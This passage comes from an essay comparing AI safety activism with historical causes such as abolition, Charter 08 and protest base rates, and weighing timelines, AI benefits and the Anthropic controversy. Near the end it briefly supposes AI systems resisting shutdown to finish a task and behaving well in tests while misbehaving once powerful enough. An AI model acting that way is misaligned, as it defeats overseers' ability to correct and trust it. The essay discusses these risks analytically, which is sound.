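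Public support for restrictions is fairly easy to see, because pollsters in democracies can ask people what they think and publish the answers. Transformer reports that in an Ada Lovelace Institute survey published in 2025, 72% of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, says such a pause is broadly popular.

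These polls do not measure how much people care. Someone can favour regulation without basing a vote on it, and feeling more comfortable with AI if it is regulated is very different from wanting to stop it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting. If she is right, turnout understates support. But small protests could equally mean that most supporters have higher priorities.

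Kuran's model fits the staff of AI companies better. Their employers can punish them, their colleagues may disapprove, and many of them own valuable shares. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and six of them signed anonymously. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticized the company for sending subpoenas to its critics, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. By September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said publicly that AI might well kill everyone. Remarks like these may lower other people's thresholds, or at least show them that they are not alone.

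But employees at an AI company may stay silent without secretly agreeing with its critics. Many probably say nothing because they like their work and think the risk is small. Within AI safety circles, people may instead feel pressure to hide their optimism. An anonymous survey of staff would be more informative than guessing, even if it showed campaigners that most staff are content. Kuran argues that exposing widespread preference falsification can set off a revolt if enough people are close to joining, but that no change in expectations can start one if they are not.

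### How quickly opinion has moved

Even people who follow public opinion closely may underestimate how much it can change, because they forget how much it already has. The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* argues that most people remember their past opinions relative to those of the people around them. Someone remembers having been "more progressive than average" and then judges what that meant by today's average. She says almost no one older than her in her circle supported gay marriage in 2000, and that the same kind of people now sincerely recall having supported it.

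Elmore sees the same forgetting about AI. When she started organizing in 2023, experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible. They thought voters did not care enough about AI, and that talk of extinction was too strange for politicians. Writing in 2026, she listed what had happened since:

- Americans ranked the danger from AI as more important than abortion or guns.
- Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority.
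- The White House used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model.
- A former White House AI official, who a year earlier had wanted to "let the private sector cook," endorsed an article saying that AI development should stop at once if its makers' direst warnings were true.

This is a striking list for three years, and the experts she quotes were too sure of themselves. But Elmore campaigns for a pause and picked changes that suited her case. A government can block a particular model without wanting to slow AI in general, and Anthropic released a newer Fable model that November. Opinion and policy can also reverse. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI law.

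Elmore writes that pausing AI "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable." That may be true of causes that win, but causes that lose also feel impossible, and they continue to feel that way. Her examples are better used to correct overconfident pessimists than to predict a victory.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from how quickly the British abolitionists changed the public's mind. Opinion did shift quickly, but Parliament didn't end the slave trade until 15 years after the great petitions of 1792. The public may also rally behind the wrong measures. The researcher Anton Leicht wrote in September 2025 that a mass movement on AI safety would probably be captured by simplistic messages and end up promoting misguided proposals.

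### What opinion cannot change

Whether researchers can make a very capable AI system safe does not depend on how many people want them to. AIDS activists changed the rules for testing drugs and the way the government spent research money, but their demonstrations could not make AZT work better. Social pressure might lead researchers to exaggerate or play down the technical difficulty, which would distort what everyone else hears about it, but it would not change the difficulty itself.

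The technical problem could still prove easier or harder than people expect. Some alignment methods have worked better than pessimists predicted, and others may fail just when they matter most. But evidence about this has to come from the technical research, not from Khomeini's misjudgment of Iranian politics.

Politics can help indirectly by giving researchers more time. Suppose an AI safety worker thinks they have a 10% chance of making advanced AI safe at the present pace, and a 30% chance if governments slow development down. If she puts the chance of a slowdown at 5%, the overall chance of success is:

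0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%

If the real chance of a slowdown is 50%, the overall chance of success is 20%. Even if she has underestimated the chance of a slowdown by a factor of ten, correcting that error would not quite double her estimate of success. If she thinks the technical chances are only 1% and 3%, the same correction raises her estimate from 1.1% to 2%.

She should therefore replace her single figure with a wide range, and make sure someone has a good bill ready in case the political situation suddenly changes. Hidden support is no reason to raise the low end of that range, because a slowdown may be even less likely than she thought.

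## The lost causes that stayed lost

Lenin lived to see his revolution, but most exiles whose revolutions never came died abroad, and few people have written about them. Anyone who looks to history for encouragement therefore hears far more about the winners. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted or won, because people have forgotten the others.

### An invented example

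Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 causes set out against long odds and 50 of them win. Later generations remember 80% of the winners but only 2% of the losers:

- Winners remembered: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- Losers remembered: 0.02 × 950 = 19

People therefore remember 59 causes, of which 40 won. That is 68%, although the true success rate was 5%.

Studying what the winners did can mislead people too. Suppose the members of all 50 winning causes kept going for 20 years, and so did the members of 600 losing causes. A historian who studied only the winners would correctly report that none of them gave up, but only 50 of the 650 persistent causes, or about 8%, won.

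Nobody knows the real percentages. The bias could be smaller than in the example, because some failed causes are famous for losing dramatically and some successful ones are forgotten because their victory now seems obvious. But it almost certainly runs in the same direction.

### Causes that resembled the winners

One partial remedy is to look for losers who did much the same things as the winners.

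Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, began arguing in 1918 that the law should treat war as a crime. Like Thomas Clarkson, he spent his own money on the cause and wrote an enormous number of letters. In 1928 fifteen countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed a pact renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and most of the world's other states later joined. The US Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the pact did not prevent the Second World War, the outcome its supporters most feared. Levinson died during that war, in 1941. Allied prosecutors later used the pact against German leaders at Nuremberg, and the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit it with helping to make conquest rarer after 1945.

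In 2008 about 300 Chinese citizens published Charter 08, a call for democracy and human rights modelled on the Czechoslovak Charter 77. More than 10,000 people eventually signed it. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main drafters, to 11 years in prison. Václav Havel went to the Chinese embassy in Prague to protest. In his statement for the trial, Liu said he was confident that China would one day be a country ruled by law, and hoped to be the last person it punished for his words. He died in custody in 2017, and China still imprisons people for what they write. Frederick Douglass was just as confident in 1857 that slavery would end, and he sounds more perceptive than Liu largely because it did end eight years later.

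Some Native nations followed much the same policy as Plenty Coups and the Crow. The Cherokee fought beside the US Army in 1814. They later adopted a written constitution, published a newspaper in their own language and sent their chief, John Ross, to lobby in Washington. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. But settlers wanted that land for cotton and had found gold on it. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died.

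The Pawnee are an even closer comparison, because they had the same main enemy as the Crow. Pawnee men began scouting for the Army in the 1860s, in campaigns against the Sioux and others. In the 1870s, under pressure from settlers and Sioux raids, the Pawnee gave up their Nebraska reservation and moved to what is now Oklahoma. By the early twentieth century only about 650 were left. The Pawnee and the Cherokee both lost their homelands despite choosing the policy that helped the Crow keep part of theirs. Both nations still exist, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 400,000 citizens.

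A movement can also win and then lose. William Lloyd Garrison edited a temperance newspaper before he took up abolition, and the two movements shared many members and methods. Frances Willard, who led the largest women's temperance organization, died in 1898. Two decades later, others won the national ban on alcohol she had wanted, but the country repealed it in 1933.

These people were no less patient, brave or well organized than the winners. Several had won partial victories, which must have looked at the time like the beginning of success. Even this sample probably makes lost causes look more successful than they usually are, since all of these people were famous enough to find. The 931 forgotten losers in the invented example would have left almost nothing to study.

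### Whether persistence was worthwhile

People tend to take two lessons from a life like Clarkson's: that those who persist usually win, and that persisting was worthwhile. Survivorship bias undermines the first, because estimating how often persistence succeeds requires counting the forgotten people who persisted and lost.

The claim about worth does not depend on such a count. Emanuel Ringelblum's colleagues had good reason to record what was happening in the Warsaw Ghetto, no matter how many other archives burned. Liu Xiaobo was living in truth, in Havel's sense, and his imprisonment does not show that he was wrong to do so.

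But the evidence for this second lesson has its own bias. People who think they wasted their lives on a cause rarely write memoirs about it, and publishers would not be eager for them. Judging whether a lost cause was worthwhile also means counting the harm to other people. The Chinese authorities kept Liu's wife, Liu Xia, under house arrest for about eight years without charging her. And some work is worthwhile mainly for its results. If Levinson's only aim had been to stop the next world war, he would have had good reason in 1941 to think he had failed, and he could not have said the letters were worth writing for their own sake.

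### Attempts to count

A base rate is the share of cases of some kind that turn out a certain way. The best-known base rates for protest movements come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Chenoweth (2020) updated the figures in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. Of the 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded and 33% failed, while 26% of the violent ones succeeded and 61% failed. The rest had limited success.

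The rates have since fallen. In the 1990s about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Since 2010 fewer than 34% have, and only 8% of violent campaigns have. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Phones and social media may also help weak campaigns grow large enough to be included in the data, which would lower the average success rate even if a strong campaign's chances had not changed.

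These numbers cover only mass campaigns, with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to remove a government or win independence for a territory. This rule excludes the eight people in Red Square, Benjamin Lay with his hollow book, and most other causes in their early years. It also excludes the campaign against the British slave trade, which did not try to overthrow anyone. Even if that campaign had been included, it might have counted as a failure, because success has to come within about a year of a campaign's peak and the abolitionists won 15 years after their largest petitions.

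The 51% success rate therefore applies to causes that have already persuaded a crowd to join. If only one attempt in twenty got that far, and half of those succeeded, the success rate for all attempts would be 2.5%.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) examined whether protest has ever helped to stop or restrain a technology, a question closer to AI safety. He was replying to the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who had argued that powerful technologies spread by default. Harrison estimated how much protest, broadly defined to include open letters, had changed the probability of particular outcomes. An estimate of 30 percentage points could mean that an outcome had a 70% chance with the protests and would have had 40% without them.

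| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to cooling the earth | 30–60 |
| Europe's unofficial halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment like Harvard's | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
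| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison disclosed that he spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests. He also chose cases in which protest might have mattered. If his estimates are roughly right, a few such cases are enough to answer Suleyman, because they show that restraint is possible. But they cannot show how often protest works, because Harrison did not count the technologies that people protested against without success. His estimates also tend to be lowest where several governments had to agree or where nuclear weapons were at stake. A worldwide halt to AI development would probably be more like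 those cases than like the cancellation of a university experiment.

A protest can also succeed and do harm. One reader of Harrison's post, who supported nuclear power and genetically modified crops, thought the people who protested against them had been wrong but that activists could still learn from their tactics.

The Sentience Institute is more cautious in its histories of social movements. Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, explains that its researchers work mostly from existing histories and choose movements that resemble the ones they want to advise, for example in whether the people who would benefit lead the movement or outsiders act for them. They treat a movement's success as only weak evidence that its tactics worked, and check whether a pattern recurs elsewhere. Their study of the American anti-abortion movement suggested that an alliance with the leaders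 of an established group could bring in large resources. A campaigner who had read only that study would have been too confident about alliances, because the researchers then looked at the movement against the death penalty and found that the formal support of religious leaders had brought little practical help.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Even a fair count of winners and losers would not show how much of the winners' success was luck. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, keeps a picture of Benjamin Lay on his desk. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and that activists' choices brought it about. He relied heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown puts more weight on the unusual moment than on what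 activists chose to do.

That moment followed the American Revolution. Until then, according to Brown's interview with Asterisk, Britain's political elite had kept quiet about slavery because almost everyone except the slaves benefited from it. During the quarrel over independence, the Americans blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, which turned slavery into a political issue. Brown gave his fullest case for contingency, the view that things could easily have gone otherwise, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to effective altruists:

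1. Slavery had been normal for most of human history. People had challenged particular practices, and slaves had always resisted, but no organized movement had tried to abolish slavery as such.
2. Slavery was still profitable in the early nineteenth century, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had stopped paying.
3. The least likely event was therefore that a movement would form at all. Once one existed and every generation had to argue about slavery, some law against it became far more likely.
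4. Without such a movement, slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its new industrial economy no longer needed them. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential, and that public pressure forced the country to act against its own economic interests. Most historians now reject the simplest version of Williams's argument, but a narrower version survives. Ryden, in *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, argues that the sugar economy faltered after 1799 and that this tipped the balance in Parliament. A 2009 review in the history journal *sehepunkte* found that Ryden's work strengthened the case that something had made abolition easier around 1807.

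Public opinion may itself have had deeper causes. Industrializing parishes sent Parliament more petitions against slavery than other places, perhaps because they had a growing middle class with few ties to the plantations. If so, something like the abolition movement might have appeared sooner or later without Clarkson. Brown told 80,000 Hours that this was the most promising way to argue against his view, though he thought it too crude. He flatly rejected the broader idea that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated, because the wealthiest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He also did not think machines would have made slaves useless, since owners had also used slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual victims.

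These explanations conflict less than they seem to. A weak sugar market could help explain why abolition passed in 1807 after failing in 1805, while Brown's argument about the American Revolution can explain why a committee had formed 20 years earlier, which the sugar market can't. But Brown admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, and his claim that slavery might have lasted another century is the least certain part of his case.

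Neither side's account supports the idea that persistence wins. If abolition was bound to happen, the campaigners' persistence mainly affected when it happened, which still mattered because each year of delay meant tens of thousands more captives. If abolition depended on an unusual moment, the campaigners made good use of an opportunity that other equally persistent people never had, including Lay, who had persisted for decades before it came.

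### People who should have stopped

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders to fight a guerrilla war and never surrender. He was still there in 1974. Planes dropped leaflets announcing that the war was over, and later letters and photographs from his family. Onoda and his three companions studied them for mistakes and decided they were forgeries. When Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker, Onoda thought the man was an impostor. One companion surrendered in 1950, and Philippine forces killed the other two in 1954 and 1972. The group is thought to have killed about 30 islanders. Onoda stopped only when his former commander, by then a bookseller, flew to Lubang and read him an order to stop fighting.

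A sense of duty, close companions and useful daily tasks have sustained people in good causes, and they sustained Onoda just as well in a war that had ended. He had plenty of evidence that the war was over, but he could explain any of it as enemy trickery.

Psychologists' favourite example of such stubbornness has proved much less reliable. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed she received messages from aliens. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them, but neither came. According to the book, the committed believers decided their goodness had averted the flood, then began seeking converts with new energy. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people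 are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and sometimes go to great lengths to remove the conflict.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. It broke up soon afterwards, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue. The researchers had also interfered. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry," and one paid observer faked messages from aliens. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over it, that he was struggling with doubt. Laughead replied, in part, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began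 writing the message that explained why the flood had not come.

Other scholars had cited the case as evidence that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this belief comes from survivorship bias, because groups that collapse are harder to study. In the cases researchers have described, the most common result was the end of the group.

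Some critics think Kelly goes too far. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs had deepened despite the failed prediction, and that a flawed study does not refute cognitive dissonance. Both men may be right, since Martin dropped the prediction about the flood but kept the belief that had produced it, and spent much of the rest of her life passing on messages from space.

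Most people, then, stop when events plainly prove them wrong. Millions of Japanese soldiers surrendered in 1945, and Onoda became famous as an exception. Thoughtful people are probably more at risk of Martin's mistake, which is to give up a failed prediction without asking what else the failure puts in doubt.

### When to change course

An AI safety worker might need to change course because the danger is smaller than they thought, because their project does not reduce it, or because somebody else could do their job better. Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. New signs that AI is dangerous, for example, do not show that a particular research method works, though its inventor may feel vindicated.

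The best time to decide what would count as failure is before it happens. Suppose a researcher gives her method a 20% chance of working. If it works, she expects an 80% chance of a clear result within two years. If it does not, she still has a 10% chance of a result that looks good by accident. After two years without any such result, the chance that the method works is:

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = about 5%

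She should probably try something else, unless she has no better option or the effort is worth it even for a 5% chance. If she had never written down what she expected, she could easily have told herself that two years was too short a test.

A campaigner can learn much less from two quiet years. If Kuran is right about how suddenly public opinion can shift, a quiet period is nearly as likely just before a breakthrough as it is when no breakthrough is coming, so it should barely change a campaigner's estimate of the chance of success. This is a legitimate reason to continue, but like Onoda's explanation, it can excuse any number of quiet years. Campaigners therefore need other tests, such as whether they are persuading people who did not already agree, whether any legislator will sponsor their bill, and whether their allies would miss them if they left. Levinson's supporters had an unusually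 clear test in 1931, when Japan, which had signed their pact, invaded Manchuria and nobody stopped it.

Predictions about the danger also need tests. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control should be able to say what behaviour they expect to see in less advanced systems, and by when. If those dates keep passing without that behaviour appearing and their estimate never changes, they should find out why. The absence of a catastrophe would not prove that the risk was low, just as the absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the risk of one was low.

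People who have given up a great deal for a cause, as Laughead had, are badly placed to judge such tests alone. It helps to agree on the tests with someone who has no stake in the answer. It also helps to treat evidence that the work is doing harm as more urgent than evidence that it is achieving little, because a project that helps AI companies build dangerous systems faster puts everyone at risk, while an ineffective one wastes one person's time.

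People can change course without leaving the cause. After eleven defeats, the abolitionists stopped relying on direct attacks on the slave trade and tried the indirect bill of 1806. Some reasons for acting also remain as strong after a failure. A researcher whose method does not work has good reason to drop it, but she has as much reason as before to tell the truth about the risk, including that her method failed.

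## How AI risk differs from the earlier causes

The abolitionists could change course after eleven defeats because Parliament would meet again. Some AI safety workers doubt they will have time for a second plan. AI risk differs from the earlier causes in at least seven other ways, and each difference weakens some of the lessons people draw from history but not others.

### A few years instead of decades

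The campaigns against slavery lasted for generations, and the Soviet dissidents worked for more than 20 years before their government fell. AI safety workers may have only a few years before AI systems become too capable for people to control.

Some of the strongest evidence for a short deadline comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and studied Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying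 that it could help other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If capability is growing twice as fast and computing power is not, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
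2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers must be doing the work of four to nine times as much labour.
3. At the faster pace the easy discoveries run out sooner, so the present figure is probably higher, perhaps ten times.
4. Better AI makes researchers faster still. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

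Cotra calls that extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Forecasters took the assessment seriously. In August the most bullish member of one well-known group gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

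A second METR study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), had more mixed results. It found that public models were improving rapidly at skills used in AI research, though their progress was becoming harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long they took people, had doubled every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time was reliable but that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

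Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolations from such tests give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI has measured in its own daily work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved at the same rate as on the original tests, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, which would make the delay longer. A deadline of a few years is therefore a serious possibility, but not an established fact.

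The Chicago scientists of June 1945 came closest to having such a deadline, because they expected other countries to catch up within three or four years. But they still had work to do when the Soviet Union tested its bomb. A short deadline weakens the lessons about patience. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning each year has a 64% chance of winning within 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only a 14% chance within three. Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

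### No second attempt

A defeated movement can usually try again, but nobody can after an existential catastrophe, because the loss is permanent by definition. Whether AI could cause such a loss is a separate question.

Of the earlier causes, the campaign against nuclear war is the most similar to AI safety, because campaigners who failed to prevent a large war might not have lived to try again. But most such wars would still have left survivors, as the worst defeats of the other movements did. Even the archivists of the Warsaw Ghetto could hope that people elsewhere would read their records.

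The possibility of a final defeat weakens the lesson that a movement can keep losing and still win later. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning each year and unlimited time will almost certainly win eventually. If there is also a 10% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends everything, the campaign's chance of winning first falls to about 34%. The possibility of a final defeat also weakens the lesson of the Concorde trial, that people can correct a mistaken treatment by running a better test.

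Ordinary political defeats are still reversible. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Anthropic had opposed. The company endorsed a successor, SB 53, which is now in force. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls SB 53 far weaker than the vetoed bill. Campaigners can learn from losing a vote, as the abolitionists did, provided the vote comes before a catastrophe.

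### Few victims to stand beside

The harm that AI safety workers fear most has not happened, so nobody can describe it from experience. Equiano could describe slavery that way, and AIDS patients could tell a hearing what was happening to them.

AI does have victims now. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions women humiliated by fake sexual images, graduates who cannot find work, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Such people are badly underrepresented in AI safety, but Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told the magazine that movements should put them at the centre because they will fight the hardest.

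Campaigners against nuclear weapons had a similar problem, since they too feared a future disaster, but they could point to the survivors of Hiroshima and the crew of a contaminated fishing boat. These people had already suffered, on a smaller scale, what the campaigners feared. The harm suffered by a moderator in Nairobi is quite different from extinction. AI safety workers have good reason to help her, but she may notice if they do it mainly to win support for another cause. The researcher Anton Leicht also worries that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will drop the risk of extinction from its demands.

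The lessons about solidarity are weaker for AI risk because it lacks victims. Clarkson could keep going by remembering particular people, but an AI safety worker has to imagine most of the people she is trying to save.

### Experts who doubt the danger

The basic facts of slavery were available to anyone who visited a slave port. Defenders of slavery lied about conditions, but nobody doubted that the ships were sailing. Experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, and the sceptics have a serious case:

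1. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Skill at these does not show that a system could run a war or a government.
2. Outside software, progress has to wait for experiments, factories and permits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did.
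3. Solving problems does not require a wish to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun has long argued that people will design AI systems' goals and will correct faults as they appear, as engineers did with aircraft.
4. The probabilities are guesses, and the people making them have no record of predicting extinctions.
5. Acting on a false alarm would be costly. It could delay useful technology, hand control of AI to a few governments or companies, and distract people from harm that is already happening.

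The first two points are reasons to expect more time, but AI progress has lately been faster than people expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. The third point is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that doesn't seek power for its own sake may still resist being shut down if that would keep it from finishing its task. Aircraft engineers also learned from crashes, and AI developers couldn't do the same if the first failure killed everyone. The fourth and fifth points are stronger. They are good reasons not to state the risk with confidence, though they don't show that it is small.

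In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the idea that its probability is fixed, like that of a dice throw. If he is right, two experts who agree about the technology could still give very different estimates of the risk because they expect different choices.

The 1950s argument over radioactive fallout is the nearest precedent for the argument over AI risk. Linus Pauling said fallout would cause many birth defects and cancers, while the physicist Edward Teller said the danger was negligible. Scientists could measure strontium in baby teeth, but no comparable measurement would settle the argument about AI.

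Disagreement about the danger from AI weakens the lessons about moral certainty. Benjamin Lay knew slavery was happening when he denounced it. A person who brings the same certainty to a disputed danger can do great harm. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, whose public chat forum he had used, condemned the attack.

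### A technology that could also save lives

Slavery made slaveholders rich at the expense of the people they enslaved, whereas the benefits of AI could reach almost everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As the head of an AI company, Amodei gains from such hopes, but even much slower medical progress would save many people.

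AIDS activists faced a smaller version of this problem when they argued over whether to delay saquinavir. Campaigners for an AI pause are asking for a much larger delay, on behalf of people who mostly have not been consulted.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, but a cut of only a tenth of a point would save 8 million. On these assumptions, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.4 points. Counting future generations would favour delay more strongly, but people who agree about the benefits of AI could still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree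 about the risk.

AI's benefits weaken any lesson from earlier causes that treats the other side as simply greedy or wrong. An AI safety worker with a sick child might well feel torn about a pause in AI development that could delay a treatment, while an abolitionist had no reason to feel that way about slave-grown sugar.

### Working for the companies one fears

Many AI safety workers are well paid, and some work for the companies whose products they fear, whereas most earlier activists were not paid by the institution they opposed. The METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

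The argument became much more public in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. One complaint, reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), is that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

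More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, the president of MIRI, and Rutger Bregman, who had held up the abolitionists as a model in his Reith Lectures. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, though the signatories plainly don't all agree about extinction.

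Anthropic's own position is that its work is a "calculated bet." The argument goes like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does.
2. It is therefore better to have companies at the front that care about safety.
3. If such a company succeeds commercially, its competitors will have to compete on safety as well.

A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic remained true to this vision. Amodei now goes further and says the whole industry must slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes from the company's investor filing that it will not slow down alone and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the leading companies set their own pace.

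The first step is the weakest, because it becomes truer as more people act on it. The third has some support, since other companies published safety policies after Anthropic did, but Anthropic has since loosened its own. The argument also leaves out how much the company speeds up the race. METR's findings make that harm look larger, though nobody can know how fast the other companies would have gone without Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) sensibly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

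Whoever is right, having so many people inside the companies changes the movement. They know things that outsiders don't, and METR could not have made its assessment without Anthropic's cooperation. But their employers decide what they can publish, and their shares lose value if campaigners stop the most advanced development. Members of the movement also disagree about who their opponents are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Others in the field work there because they think it is the least likely to.

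The atomic scientists also built the thing they feared, but unlike some AI safety workers, they did not own shares in it. The New York Manumission Society is a closer parallel because many of its members owned slaves. This overlap between the movement and the people it opposes weakens lessons that depend on a clear line between them, such as those about refusal and loyalty to one's own side.

### A problem that no vote can solve

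Parliament could end British slavery by passing and enforcing a law, but no law can make a very capable AI system safe if nobody knows how. A law could forbid building such systems, but it would have to hold everywhere until researchers found a way to make them safe, or forever if they never did.

AIDS activists faced the same difficulty, but doctors could at least see which patients recovered. An AI system that behaves well in tests may misbehave once it is powerful enough to get away with it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether it will.

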